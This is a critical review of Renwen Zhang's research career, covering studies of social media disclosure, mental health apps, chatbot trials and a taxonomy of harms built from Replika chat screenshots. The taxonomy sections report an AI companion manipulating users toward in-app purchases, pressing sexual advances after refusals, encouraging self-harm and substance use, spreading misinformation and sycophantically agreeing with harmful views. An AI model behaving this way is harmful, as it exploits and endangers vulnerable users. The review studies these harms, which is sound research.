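# Renwen Zhang: career and research on technology, wellbeing and AI companions

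## Training, posts and collaborators

Renwen Zhang is a communication scholar in Singapore who studies how digital technology affects people's wellbeing and relationships. She is a Nanyang Assistant Professor at the Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), and was previously an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Her early research was on social media and mental health apps. Most of her recent work is on AI companions, conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Her best-known publication, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is a taxonomy of the harmful behaviour of one such companion. It appeared online first and was published the next year at CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers.

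At NTU, Zhang heads the SWEET Lab (*Social Well-being, Empathy, and Emerging Technologies*). According to the university's page on it, the lab studies how digital technologies affect wellbeing and social relationships, and designs technologies to promote social connection, empathy and mental health. Her best-known paper is a catalogue of harms, but one of her grants was for chatbots to help older adults with their social connections.

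### Education

Zhang has a BA in international journalism from Shanghai International Studies University, with a minor in English language and literature, according to a biography from her NUS years that the course directory Coursalytics reproduces on its page *Renwen Zhang*. She then earned an MPhil in communication from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a PhD in Media, Technology, and Society from Northwestern University.

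Most of this checks out, although it comes from a directory that copies biographies from elsewhere, which is not a great source for a CV. A Northwestern University lab page from Zhang's first year as a doctoral student lists her master's degree in communication from Hong Kong and her BA in journalism from China, along with the email address she used on her early papers. The directory is the only source for which two universities awarded those degrees.

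The lab page also shows that Zhang was at first working on a project about Kenya. She said she studied how technologies help people change their health behaviour and help patients communicate with the people who treat them. She soon began studying social media too. *The stress-buffering effect of self-disclosure on Facebook* (2017), which she wrote alone and submitted in February of that year, examines college students under stress and what they told others about it. Self-disclosure means telling another person (or, in her later work, a machine) private things about oneself.

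Her dissertation, *Social Media Disclosure Ecology*, also examined why people share negative emotions and stressful experiences on social media, and how they decide what to share. Zhang uses "ecology" to describe how the influences on disclosure affect one another: a person's traits, their closeness to the audience, the platform's features, and the norms of the time. She surveyed 470 people online and interviewed 20 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

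Zhang probably received her doctorate in 2021. Her biography gives no dates, but her dissertation file was uploaded to Northwestern's repository on 28 June 2021. It is unclear who supervised the dissertation. Madhu Reddy, a senior co-author of hers in the same department, may have done so, but co-authorship does not confirm it.

Combining a survey with interviews is an example of mixed methods, the use of statistical analysis and close reading of interviews or texts in the same study. Zhang has used mixed methods for most of her career. A clearer example is *Clinically Meaningful Use of Mental Health Apps and its Effects on Depression*, a 2019 paper by Zhang, Nicholas and colleagues. The apps logged everything a user did in them. The usual approach to such logs, counting how often or for how long someone opened an app, treats a person who taps a notification and closes the app much like one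 who works through an exercise.

Five psychologists who had helped design the apps first picked out events in the log that pointed to real engagement, such as finishing an exercise or recording the day's activities. Zhang and her co-author Jennifer Nicholas then sorted these 106 markers by hand. They did the first 20 together to agree on a scheme, drawing on interviews with 32 users and on earlier research. They sorted the rest separately, and a third author settled disagreements. This left 67 activities of six types, including setting goals and tracking one's own moods and habits. After this sorting, the team tested whether the activities were associated with changes in users' depression and anxiety.

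The method is appealing because its numbers measure something a psychologist would recognise. The risk is that all later results depend on the judgement of the people doing the sorting, so it matters how many of them there were and how they handled disagreement. Both points also apply to her studies of AI companions.

(Anyone looking for the early work should know that Zhang seems to have gone by Alice at Northwestern. The 2019 paper refers to her as "AZ" where it explains who did the sorting.)

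### Posts in Singapore

Zhang's first post in Singapore was in the Department of Communications and New Media at NUS. Her start date is unclear, but she was there by December 2023, when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*. She probably arrived after finishing her dissertation in 2021.

The biography from this period divides her research into two strands. One was about how people disclose things and find support on social media, including how they manage their privacy. The other was about the design and use of digital health technology, where she had worked with clinical psychologists on whether apps reduce depression and anxiety. The biography does not mention AI companions, but her later move to studying them seems less abrupt given these two strands, since a person who tells a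 chatbot about a bad week is both disclosing distress and using something like a mental health app.

Zhang moved from NUS to NTU in 2025. *Deconstructing Depression Stigma* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still gave an NUS address for her on 9 February. By 5 November she was at NTU, which congratulated her on a grant that day in *Asst Prof Renwen Zhang Receives Prestigious Google Academic Research Award (GARA)*. The date of the move is difficult to narrow down further. A university feature from January 2026 has a photograph of "Nanyang Assistant Professor Renwen Zhang" at Google's Tokyo office in April 2025, but the caption presumably uses her title at the time of writing. Coursalytics still lists her in her former post at NUS.

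### Chatbots, AI companions and Replika

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that converses with a person in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fitting replies. It is harder to say which chatbots count as AI companions, and Zhang's answer has changed.

In the 2024 taxonomy paper, Zhang and colleagues defined AI companions by their intended purpose. They counted systems designed for emotional support, companionship and simulated relationships, with features that served those purposes, namely an avatar, a personality that the user can adjust and a memory of earlier conversations. They included Replika and Character.AI, and contrasted them with ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa, which are general-purpose products that people mostly use for tasks.

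By 2026, Zhang's work defined AI companionship by how people use a chatbot. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots. Seventeen of them used ChatGPT, and only one used Replika. Some had customised ChatGPT to make it more intimate, for instance by building a personalised version. *Understanding the Hidden Social Harms of Human–AI Interaction* (2026), a Nanyang Technological University feature on Zhang's work, uses the same broad definition. It says an AI can be a companion without claiming the role, because users often assign it that role themselves over many emotionally meaningful conversations.

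The broad definition seems better, if only because it would be strange to study close relationships with chatbots without including the one most of these 25 people used. (The researchers recruited this small group through Chinese social media, so the proportions are weak evidence about users in general.) But it makes the earlier findings harder to apply, because evidence about a product whose makers want users to feel attached may not carry over to a general assistant that some users have turned into a partner.

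Much of that earlier evidence comes from Replika, a companion app that Luka, Inc. launched in 2017. The user creates a digital character that adapts to their personality and preferences as they talk, and that can act as a friend or romantic partner. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023. Luka can also change the character itself. In 2023 it abruptly removed the erotic role-play feature and, as Zhang and Xie recount, restored it after a public outcry.

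Replika suits researchers because its users like to post screenshots of their chats. Conversations with a companion are private, so outsiders rarely see many of them, and much of the earlier research relied on surveys and interviews. But the largest Replika forum on Reddit had over 79,000 members in October 2024, and many of their posts include pieces of actual chats, which Zhang and colleagues call conversation excerpts. An excerpt is direct evidence of what the app produced, and the post around it often shows how the user felt about it. However, users choose what to share, presumably chats that moved, amused or upset them, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the excerpts do not cover the full range of everyday conversations.

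### Collaborators

Zhang's collaborators at Northwestern gave her access to clinical research. Reddy, who works on health technology, belonged to Zhang's department, Communication Studies, and to the medical school's Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies. David Mohr, a clinical psychologist, was at the same center. The 2019 paper reused data from an eight-week randomised trial of IntelliCare, a suite of mental health apps, with 301 participants who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. A doctoral student in communication would have struggled to run such a trial alone, because it needs recruitment, coaches and a safety board.

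Mohr kept working with Zhang after she left for Singapore. He and Robert Kraut, of the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, co-authored the 2023 review of mental health chatbots. The review's lead author was Han Li, who was in Zhang's department at NUS and whose work is largely computational. Li also led *Finding Love in Algorithms*, a collaboration with Zhang that studies Replika screenshots and connects different kinds of conversation with the emotions users expressed.

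Her most regular partner from outside communication research is probably Yi-Chieh Lee, a computer scientist at NUS. Lee co-wrote the 2023 review and the taxonomy, and the two have kept working together since Zhang changed universities. Han Meng, from the NUS School of Computing, often works with them. Meng led the 2025 depression stigma paper, which used AI both to collect people's views and to analyse them. Meng also led *What is Stigma Attributed to?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of interviews on mental health stigma that experts had labelled by hand. Zhang and Lee are co-authors of both papers.

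Of the taxonomy's six authors, four were in communication departments (Zhang, Li and Jinyuan Zhan at NUS, and Hongyuan Gan at Hong Kong Baptist University) and two, Meng and Lee, were in computing. The project needed people who could extract text from tens of thousands of images and people who knew the research on how human relationships go wrong, though the affiliations don't show who did what.

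Zhang's 2026 papers include some new co-authors. Lezi Xie, who co-wrote the interview study with Zhang, is in the Department of Communication at the University of California, Davis. Jian Chai and Yuntao Lin joined Zhang, Meng and Lee on CompanionHarm, a benchmark (a fixed set of labelled cases for scoring AI systems) for detecting harm in conversations with AI companions. Zhang also worked with Yunhao Yuan, Jiaxun Zhang, Talayeh Aledavood and Koustuv Saha on a CHI 2026 paper about the mental health effects of AI companions. That paper is listed in the references of *CompanionSafe* (2026), and its title suggests that it again uses mixed methods, combining social media data with users' own perspectives.

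Renwen Zhang is likely to be confused with Yutong Zhang, a different researcher at Stanford University who also studies AI companions and has published with Kraut. The bibliography of *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) lists three papers by Renwen Zhang just before Yutong Zhang's "Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being". A citation to "Zhang et al." on this subject could refer to either researcher, so the first name is worth checking.

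### Awards

Zhang has received two research awards from Google. Google gave the smaller, a $30,000 gift, through its programme for South and Southeast Asia while she was at the National University of Singapore. It was for a project on culturally sensitive chatbots to strengthen older adults' social connections, according to the university's undated announcement, *Congratulations to Dr. Zhang Renwen on Receiving USD30K from Google*.

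The larger award is the 2025 Google Academic Research Award, worth $100,000, for a project on assessing the social and emotional harms of AI. NTU's announcement mentions only Zhang, but Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* lists her and Lee as joint recipients. NTU calls the project "Developing a Taxonomy and Assessment Framework for Socio-Emotional AI Harms", while Google calls it "Developing a User-centered Framework for Socio-Emotional AI Harm Assessment", but these are almost certainly the same project. Google makes chatbots, so it is funding research into a kind of harm that its own products could cause, though that is no reason to dismiss the results.

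Nanyang Technological University also says that Zhang was among the Stanford World's Top 2% Scientists for 2023–2025. That ranking relies on citation counts, whereas the Google awards were for particular pieces of work.

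## Surveys and trials: from social media and mental health apps to chatbots

Zhang's early research examined what people gain or risk when they disclose distress on social media, and whether mental health apps help their users. She relied mainly on surveys and trial data, and her later work with colleagues on chatbots used some of the same methods.

### Disclosing distress on Facebook

Earlier studies had found mixed results on whether posting about distress on Facebook helps. Putting distress into words may bring relief, and friends can only help with problems they know about. But people often dislike hearing complaints, and an unanswered post may make its author feel worse. Zhang suspected that the results were mixed partly because the studies had not accounted for how much stress people were already under.

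For her 2017 paper, Zhang handed out 850 questionnaires to students in 17 classes at a Hong Kong university and got back 573 usable ones, 560 of them from Facebook users. The students rated how stressful recent events had been, such as heavy schoolwork or trouble with parents. They reported how much they disclosed on Facebook and how intimate, honest and deliberate their disclosures were. They also rated their satisfaction with life and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. About 36% scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for depression.

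Zhang looked for a stress-buffering effect, in which stress does less harm to people who disclose more. She found a small one, and only for some kinds of disclosure. The link between stress and depression was weaker among students who disclosed deliberately, but the amount, intimacy and honesty of disclosure made no clear difference. All the buffering effects together explained about 1% of the variation in depression. Intimate and deliberate disclosure also seemed to soften the effect of stress on life satisfaction, but honesty seemed to make it worse. Among highly stressed students, those who disclosed more honestly were less satisfied with their lives.

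Disclosure had no direct link with depression or life satisfaction. Any general benefit probably came through other people. Students who disclosed more received more advice and encouragement from Facebook friends, and those who received more felt better supported overall. However, students who disclosed a lot of intimate things felt less supported. Zhang took this to mean that intimate disclosure reduced their sense of support, but people who already lacked support may have turned to Facebook. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first. The same problem affects surveys of AI companions, since lonely people may be more likely to seek one out.

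### What people do with mental health apps

The 2019 study of the IntelliCare apps had a similar problem, although its data came from a randomised trial. IntelliCare consisted of 12 small apps, each built around one technique such as relaxation, and a hub that connected them. All participants had the apps. Researchers randomised only whether participants also got text messages from a coach and whether the hub recommended new apps to them each week. People could join with symptoms of anxiety alone, so some may not have been depressed, though the average PHQ-9 score at the start was 13.

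Zhang and colleagues called the 67 activities they had picked out of the app logs "clinically meaningful use". They combined the six types of activity into three clusters because people who did a lot of one type tended to do a lot of the others. The learning cluster covered reading or listening to material and writing one's own, such as a self-affirming statement. Goal setting included scheduling. Self-tracking meant logging moods or activities and reviewing them. Participants did these activities a median of 400 times over the eight-week trial, in a median of only three hours of use.

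For each cluster, the team split participants into quarters by how often they engaged in it, and compared the other quarters' final PHQ-9 scores with those of the least active quarter. They adjusted for starting scores, coaching and recommendations. A negative number in the table means less depression at the end than in the least active quarter, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

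| Type of use | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | +0.64 | −2.17* | −1.22 |
| Goal setting | −0.62 | −2.08* | −0.76 |
| Self-tracking | −2.46* | −1.94* | −1.92* |
| All meaningful activities | −2.00* | −2.07* | −2.05* |
| Number of sessions | −1.44* | −2.38* | −2.45* |

Self-tracking was associated with depression scores about two points lower at every level of use above the minimum, but for learning and goal setting only the moderate group did clearly better. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks principle" and suggest that apps should encourage the right amount of use. That probably reads too much into the numbers, because the moderate and heavy groups for learning differed by about one point, which may well be chance given how uncertain the estimates are. None of the three clusters predicted anxiety.

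Meaningful use also predicted depression no better than counting sessions. The two models, which included participants' starting scores, explained 27.3% and 27.9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they had correctly identified the parts of the apps that matter. Another reading is that sorting by hand did not improve prediction, although it gave app designers something more specific to work with.

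More importantly, none of this shows that the activities caused the improvement. The trial randomised coaching and recommendations, but participants chose how much to track their moods. Someone who starts to feel better in the third week because a stressful project has ended may then have the energy to log their moods every day, and the data will show a heavy user who recovered. Adjusting for how depressed they were at the start doesn't help, because the change came later. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues point out that people whose depression is harder to treat might use some features more, which would make heavy use look useless. And since everyone had the apps, the trial couldn't show how many people would have recovered without them.

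Zhang and colleagues accept that causal claims are difficult here and call for experiments on individual features. For instance, a trial could give the self-tracking tools to a random half of users. (Mohr, the senior author, also had a financial interest in the apps, as part-owner of a company with a licence for IntelliCare.)

Some evidence suggests that people can feel better before they start setting goals. Kornfield, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy is a Finite Resource*, drew on 27 weekly interviews with five people who had depression. When their energy was low, they wanted distractions such as television or video games and could manage only small tasks. On better days they set goals, built routines and saved encouraging material for the next bad spell. Kornfield and colleagues suggest that apps should reach people on good days too, for example by letting them write messages to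 their future selves. In the IntelliCare data, goal setting that followed improvement would look the same as goal setting that caused it. Five people are too few to show how common this pattern is.

### Trials of chatbots

Randomised trials comparing chatbot users with non-users avoid much of this problem. The 2023 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues combined 15 such trials, with 1,744 participants in total. It covered chatbots that use AI to interpret what a person writes or says, and left out those that only follow a fixed script.

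The review measures effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average scores of the chatbot and control groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.12) and psychological distress, a broader category, by 0.70 (0.18 to 1.22). The estimate for psychological wellbeing was 0.32 (−0.13 to 0.78), so there may have been no benefit. Only eight trials measured wellbeing, compared with 13 for distress. The interval for anxiety was too wide to show much about the effect.

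The effect on distress was 1.07 among people with a diagnosed illness or symptoms of a mental health problem, but only 0.11 among everyone else. This makes sense, since people who aren't distressed have little room to improve. The effect was also larger for middle-aged and older adults than for younger people (0.85 against 0.64), and for chatbots that used voice or several media than for those that used only text (0.83 against 0.67). Chatbots in phone apps and messaging services reduced distress, while those on websites had no effect.

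Generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, had an effect of 1.24, compared with 0.52 for retrieval-based ones, which choose from a stored set. There is little evidence that today's chatbots would do better still. Only four of the 15 trials used generative chatbots, and two of those recruited students with symptoms of depression or anxiety, the kind of people who benefited most anyway. Li and colleagues also say that the two trials with the most influence on the overall result both used generative chatbots, but they list one of these, a WhatsApp chatbot for women with breast cancer, as retrieval-based in their table. The other ran partly on GPT-2, a much weaker language model than the ones people use now.

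The averages need some caution. Trial results varied far more than chance would explain, which suggests that the review averaged quite different things. Only two of the 15 trials had a low risk of bias, partly because it is hard to hide from people whether they are talking to a chatbot. Li and colleagues rated the evidence on distress as moderate quality, which seems generous. Too few studies followed people up for the team to estimate lasting effects.

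Newer reviews have appeared, including *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* by Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the same journal. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that earlier reviews often mixed different age groups, kinds of intervention and comparison groups, which is true of the 2023 review. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a larger meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants, which found short-term improvements, including in anxiety, that did not consistently last.

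The 2023 review offers even less evidence about AI companions. Most of the studies it covered were of chatbots that deliver therapy or teach people about mental health. Only one of the pooled trials used Replika, and it had college students talk to the app for 20 minutes, which is too short to form a relationship. The feedback on the chatbots may be more relevant. Users most often praised the chatbots' empathy and complained of being misunderstood. But none of the studies tested whether a sense of relationship with the chatbot explained why people improved.

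### Helping a chatbot

Helping other people tends to make the helper feel better. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), including Zhang and Lee, asked whether helping a chatbot has the same effect. Most research on chatbots and wellbeing has instead examined what chatbots can do for people.

They recruited participants online and told them that the task was to test a chat interface. A chatbot called Chati, which ran partly on GPT-4, then said it was developing a messaging app and asked for help. Helping meant answering five questions, such as what people liked about the app they used most. The analysis included 295 people, of whom 259 helped and 36 were in a control group that skipped this part.

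The helpers were in eight groups, one for each combination of three conditions. Chati either told people that helping was optional or just asked them to help. It either explained how their answers were useful or just thanked them. Some people first had a friendly five-minute chat with it about music and films, while others filled in a questionnaire. The conditions correspond to the psychological needs for autonomy (acting by choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

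Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among the helpers and by 0.16 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in positive mood, negative mood or self-esteem. Loneliness fell by about 0.6 points when helping was optional, and by about the same amount when Chati explained how the answers were useful. Without the choice, or without the explanation, it fell by about 0.3, which was not clearly better than not helping. The friendly chat had no detectable additional effect.

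A serious flaw in the experiment is that the team dropped 93 people who declined to help. The control group had no chance to decline, so it presumably still included people who would have. Many of the refusals probably came from the groups in which Chati called helping optional. If so, part of the apparent benefit of having a choice may come from comparing willing helpers with a more mixed group.

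It is also unclear whether helping itself made participants feel less lonely. The control group went straight to the final questionnaire, while the helpers had a longer conversation with a chatbot that expressed interest in them and thanked them, and this attention could have reduced their loneliness instead. The team measured loneliness right after the conversation and did not follow up later, so any benefit may have been brief.

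Zhu and colleagues propose "Reciprocal AI", meaning chatbots that ask for help as well as give it. They warn that fake requests could damage trust, though Chati's messaging app seems to have been invented. They also suggest that when users offer Replika emotional support, it should tell them their support is valuable. Users might like this, but it could also make them feel responsible for a piece of software. Zhang's taxonomy of the harms Replika can cause appeared at the same conference.

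### The turn to Replika

Zhang began studying Replika before either of these chatbot papers came out. In a 2026 podcast, ASEM InfoBoard's *‘Humanised’ AI*, she said she started during the pandemic, before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. She had noticed people talking about an appealing chatbot that understood their emotions and responded with empathy. She called its users at the time a subculture, "a very small group of people turning to AI".

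Zhang says that emotional relationships with AI took off suddenly in 2023, once ChatGPT had become popular. She attributes this largely to better language models, but also thinks that many people were already lonely and that the pandemic had made this worse.

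## What conversations with Replika showed

Li and Zhang's 2024 study of users' emotions relies on Replika screenshots from Reddit, as does the taxonomy of harmful behaviour. The screenshots almost certainly come from the same collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Anything unusual about the chats people choose to post will affect both.

### Love, sadness and fear

In an interview for Yale Scientific's *Love in the Digital Age*, Zhang said that using Replika in 2020 prompted the research by making her wonder why people talk to an AI companion and how this affects their mental health.

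She and Li used computational methods to analyse more than 35,000 screenshots and posts, and found seven common kinds of exchange: intimacy, small talk, self-disclosure, play and fantasy, customising the companion, harmful acts by the chatbot, and breakdowns in communication. They then examined how each kind related to joy, love, sadness, fear, anger and surprise.

Intimate exchanges were associated with both love and sadness. Li and Zhang call this a paradox of emotional connection, and think users enjoy the affection but are sad that it comes from a machine. A simpler explanation for some of the sadness may be that Luka removed erotic role-play. If the posts run to March 2023, as they do in the taxonomy, they include the weeks after the removal, when many users were presumably writing about intimacy because they had just lost it.

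Users expressed more fear when Replika seemed to have a mind of its own, usually during deep personal conversations. Li and Zhang link this fear to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. In one excerpt from the taxonomy paper, Replika said it sometimes felt as if it had a body it couldn't control, and the user asked how self-aware it was.

Harmful acts and technical failures were associated with anger, fear or sadness. Customising a Replika was associated with more joy and less fear and sadness, though people who are already fond of their companion may be more likely to customise it.

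### Building the taxonomy

For the taxonomy, Zhang and colleagues downloaded public posts from 14 March 2017 to 14 March 2023, which contained 40,243 images. They extracted the words with text-recognition software and dropped 4,853 images that had no usable text. This left 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the posts they appeared in. The team separated the two speakers by their position on the screen, where Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right.

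Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. They began with categories from existing lists of AI harms, such as financial loss, but these lists focused on consequences and had no place for manipulation or infidelity. The team therefore switched to describing what the chatbot did, and borrowed categories from research on how people treat one another badly in close relationships. The final list had 13 kinds of behaviour in six groups. Both researchers coded the first 800 excerpts independently, in two rounds of 400, and then split the other 1,200.

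Zhang and colleagues classed 454 of the 2,000 excerpts as harmful. They counted an excerpt as actual harm if the user reported harm or reacted with an emotion such as anger, sadness or fear, and as potential harm if they thought Replika's behaviour could lead to harm, whatever the user's reaction. They don't report how many cases there were of each.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the remaining 33,390 excerpts. The team gave it definitions and examples, and it returned a category and a short reason for each one, or a zero if it found no harm.

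The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches two coders would get by chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two researchers was over 0.67 for every category. Between GPT-4o's labels and the human labels for the 2,000 excerpts, it was 0.66, which Zhang and colleagues consider acceptable.

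It is easier to see what 0.66 means with a rough calculation. The researchers called 22.7% of the sample harmful, and the final figure for the whole dataset was 29.3%. If GPT-4o also called 29.3% of the sample harmful, the two would agree on about 61% of excerpts by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they actually agreed on about 87%. That sounds good, but the other 13% would be some 260 excerpts, in a sample where people had found only 454 harmful ones. (This treats every label as simply harmful or not harmful.)

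The gap between 22.7% and 29.3% is also too large to be chance, since a random sample of 2,000 should land within about two percentage points of the true figure. GPT-4o probably labelled too much as harmful. If the researchers' rate of 22.7% held throughout, there would be about 8,000 harmful excerpts, but the paper reports 10,371. The researchers may also have missed some harmful excerpts, since only one of them read each of the last 1,200 excerpts.

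The team also reviewed 30 excerpts from each category that GPT-4o had labelled harmful, with a kappa of 0.75. This supports the labels GPT-4o gave, but the review did not test for harmful excerpts it missed.

### What Replika did

The table shows the six groups. The last column divides the number of cases by all 35,390 excerpts.

| Category | What it includes | Cases | Share of harmful cases | Share of all excerpts |
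|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| Misinformation | False claims about the world or about Replika | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Insults, biased opinions | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging, acting out or making light of either | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
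| Privacy violations | Breaching users' privacy, or implying it | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report the shares of harmful cases, which are easy to mistake for shares of all conversations. Sexual misconduct, the most common single behaviour apart from misinformation, had 1,678 cases. That is 16.3% of the harmful cases but only 4.7% of the excerpts. Self-harm and suicide came up in 304 cases, or just under 1% of excerpts. (The cases in the table add up to 10,314, although the text of the paper gives the total as 10,371. The difference is too small to matter.)

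The harassment and violence category is very mixed, and includes Replika making sexual advances after users had told it to stop. Some users who complained of advances thought of Replika as just a friend, and some were underage. Zhang and colleagues say outrage over the advances led Luka to shut down erotic role-play.

But most of the physical aggression took place in role-play, where users type out imaginary actions. One popular challenge on the forum was to give Replika a virtual knife or gun and see what it did. Someone who did this for fun and someone trying to make the sexual messages stop could both have been counted in the largest category.

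Relational transgression means AI behaviour that breaks the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. About half of these cases were disregard. For instance, when a user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. A friend who said this would be callous, but a chatbot of that period had probably failed to follow the conversation. Li and Zhang's study might well have treated the same exchange as a communication breakdown. The user was angry either way, but the distinction affects how to fix the problem, because a better language model should follow conversations more reliably but could also be better at manipulation.

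The other transgressions are harder to attribute to confusion. Replika told one user to leave work early to spend more time with it, which the team classed as control, and asked another for a necklace from the in-app shop, which they classed as manipulation. Infidelity included cases such as Replika confessing to a crush on someone else.

Among the smaller categories, misinformation ranges from calling the French Open a golf tournament to conspiracy theories about vaccines, and includes Replika's claims to be more than an AI. Privacy violations include cases where Replika seemed to know a user's nickname or what they were wearing. These cases show that some users felt watched, but they are weak evidence that the app was spying on anyone, because a chatbot can guess correctly or make things up.

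### Who starts the harm

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles the AI can play, depending on who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI takes part.

| | The AI takes part directly | The AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI starts it** | Perpetrator: Replika tells a user they aren't good at anything | Instigator: Replika brings up smoking and says it is cool |
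| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: a user passes Replika an imaginary joint, and it joins in | Enabler: a user jokes about dunking their head in nuclear waste, and Replika plays along |

The roles are meant to help decide who is responsible. Zhang and colleagues think developers are most clearly accountable when the AI is a perpetrator. When it is an instigator, its design may be at fault, and when it is a facilitator or enabler, it may lack safeguards. However, one company usually trains the chatbot, designs it and decides on its safeguards, so the roles do little to divide the blame.

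Zhang and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on who starts the harm. If the AI does, the remedy is to audit its training data and moderate what it produces. If the user does, the system needs to recognise a risky conversation and respond well, and in serious cases pass it to a human moderator or therapist. They acknowledge that this has to be balanced against privacy, and that users often find scripted crisis messages inauthentic.

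The typology can be hard to apply because a screenshot may not show who started the exchange. A threat that looks unprovoked could follow several minutes of the user asking for one. Facilitators and enablers are also hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples of a facilitator, Replika tells a user who wanted to drink heavily that it would be a pleasure to help, but it could help only with words, and that is hard to distinguish from encouragement. The paper has no counts for the four roles, so it is unclear which was most common.

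### Relational harm and algorithmic conformity

Zhang and colleagues draw on these findings to propose a new type of potential harm, relational harm, which is damage to a person's relationships with other people or to their ability to form and keep them. It differs from relational transgression, which is something the chatbot does to the user. For example, a Replika insulting a user is a transgression, but it causes relational harm only if the user's relationships with other people suffer.

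They describe two ways existing relationships could suffer. Time with Replika may replace time with friends and family, especially when the app prompts users to spend more time on it. An AI partner may also harm a user's relationship with a human partner. Some users said they had both, often hiding the AI relationship from their human partner.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abuse by an AI companion could damage a user's ability to form relationships, as psychological abuse by people can. They also see a risk in algorithmic conformity, an AI's tendency to affirm whatever the user says, even when it is harmful. Replika agreed with users who belittled themselves and with users who supported Hitler, and some people on the forum complained of its "positivity bias". Someone who gets used to constant agreement might become worse at listening, seeing another person's side or resolving an argument.

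This is plausible, but the study can't show that it happens because Zhang and colleagues did not follow users over time or measure their social skills. They say the direct consequences of Replika's behaviour were outside the study's scope. Algorithmic conformity also isn't one of the 13 categories, so there is no estimate of how common it was.

Newer evidence suggests that Replika still agrees too readily. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable or high-risk users, including people with depression and eating disorders, and talk to Replika in 25 risky scenarios. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and it often mirrored or normalised what the user said. The share of harmful replies reached 62.5% in scenarios where a user with an eating disorder talked about compensating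 for food they had eaten. Most replies expressed curiosity or care, and almost none expressed disapproval.

Juneja and Lomidze counted single replies in scenarios designed to be risky, while Zhang and colleagues counted longer excerpts that users had chosen to post, so the 15.2% doesn't mean that Replika has become half as harmful since the taxonomy. Juneja and Lomidze also used simulated people, so their test can't show whether agreement damages anyone's relationships.

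### What the excerpts leave out

The 29.3% figure is probably higher than the rate of harm in everyday use of Replika, because users are more likely to post a shocking reply than a pleasant chat about dinner. Some behaviours could instead be underrepresented, because a user who felt ashamed or badly hurt might not want to show the conversation to strangers.

The data are also old. They end on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and the paper combines all six years, so a clumsy reply from 2018 counts the same as one from 2023. Current companions write much more fluently. I would be surprised if the mix of harms were still the same, with as many replies that lose track of the conversation and as few that manipulate the user.

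Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied one app, people who post on Reddit may differ from other users, and the screenshots leave out context. Many posts had no emotional reaction to use as evidence, and GPT-4o may have mislabelled subtle cases. They also did not cover users' abuse of the chatbot, which they think could affect how people treat one another.

The list of behaviours is more reliable than the percentages. A few genuine screenshots are enough to show that Replika sometimes ignored a refusal or encouraged someone to hurt themselves, even if the people who posted the screenshots were not typical users.

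### Later use and criticism

Other researchers have mainly used the categories. *CompanionSafe* bases its safety tests on all 13. Its developers had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 turn each category into specific behaviours to test for, then reviewed those behaviours by hand. They mention two other 2026 studies that adopted the taxonomy, one of which is probably Zhang's own CompanionHarm benchmark.

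*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) criticises earlier work, probably including the taxonomy, for coding the chatbot's behaviour without considering what a vulnerable user had just said. The criticism is fair for the percentages, which don't distinguish a cheerful reply to a joke from the same reply to a suicidal user, but less fair for the four roles, which depend partly on what the user did.

A companion could also be harmful without ever sending a bad message. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses traits such as the lack of any natural end to the relationship, and quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. A taxonomy of harmful messages could easily miss this situation, because nothing in it need be abusive or manipulative.

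Knox and colleagues also use a stricter definition of harm, under which a companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Zhang's data can't show whether this happened, though most of Knox and colleagues' own causal claims are also speculative.

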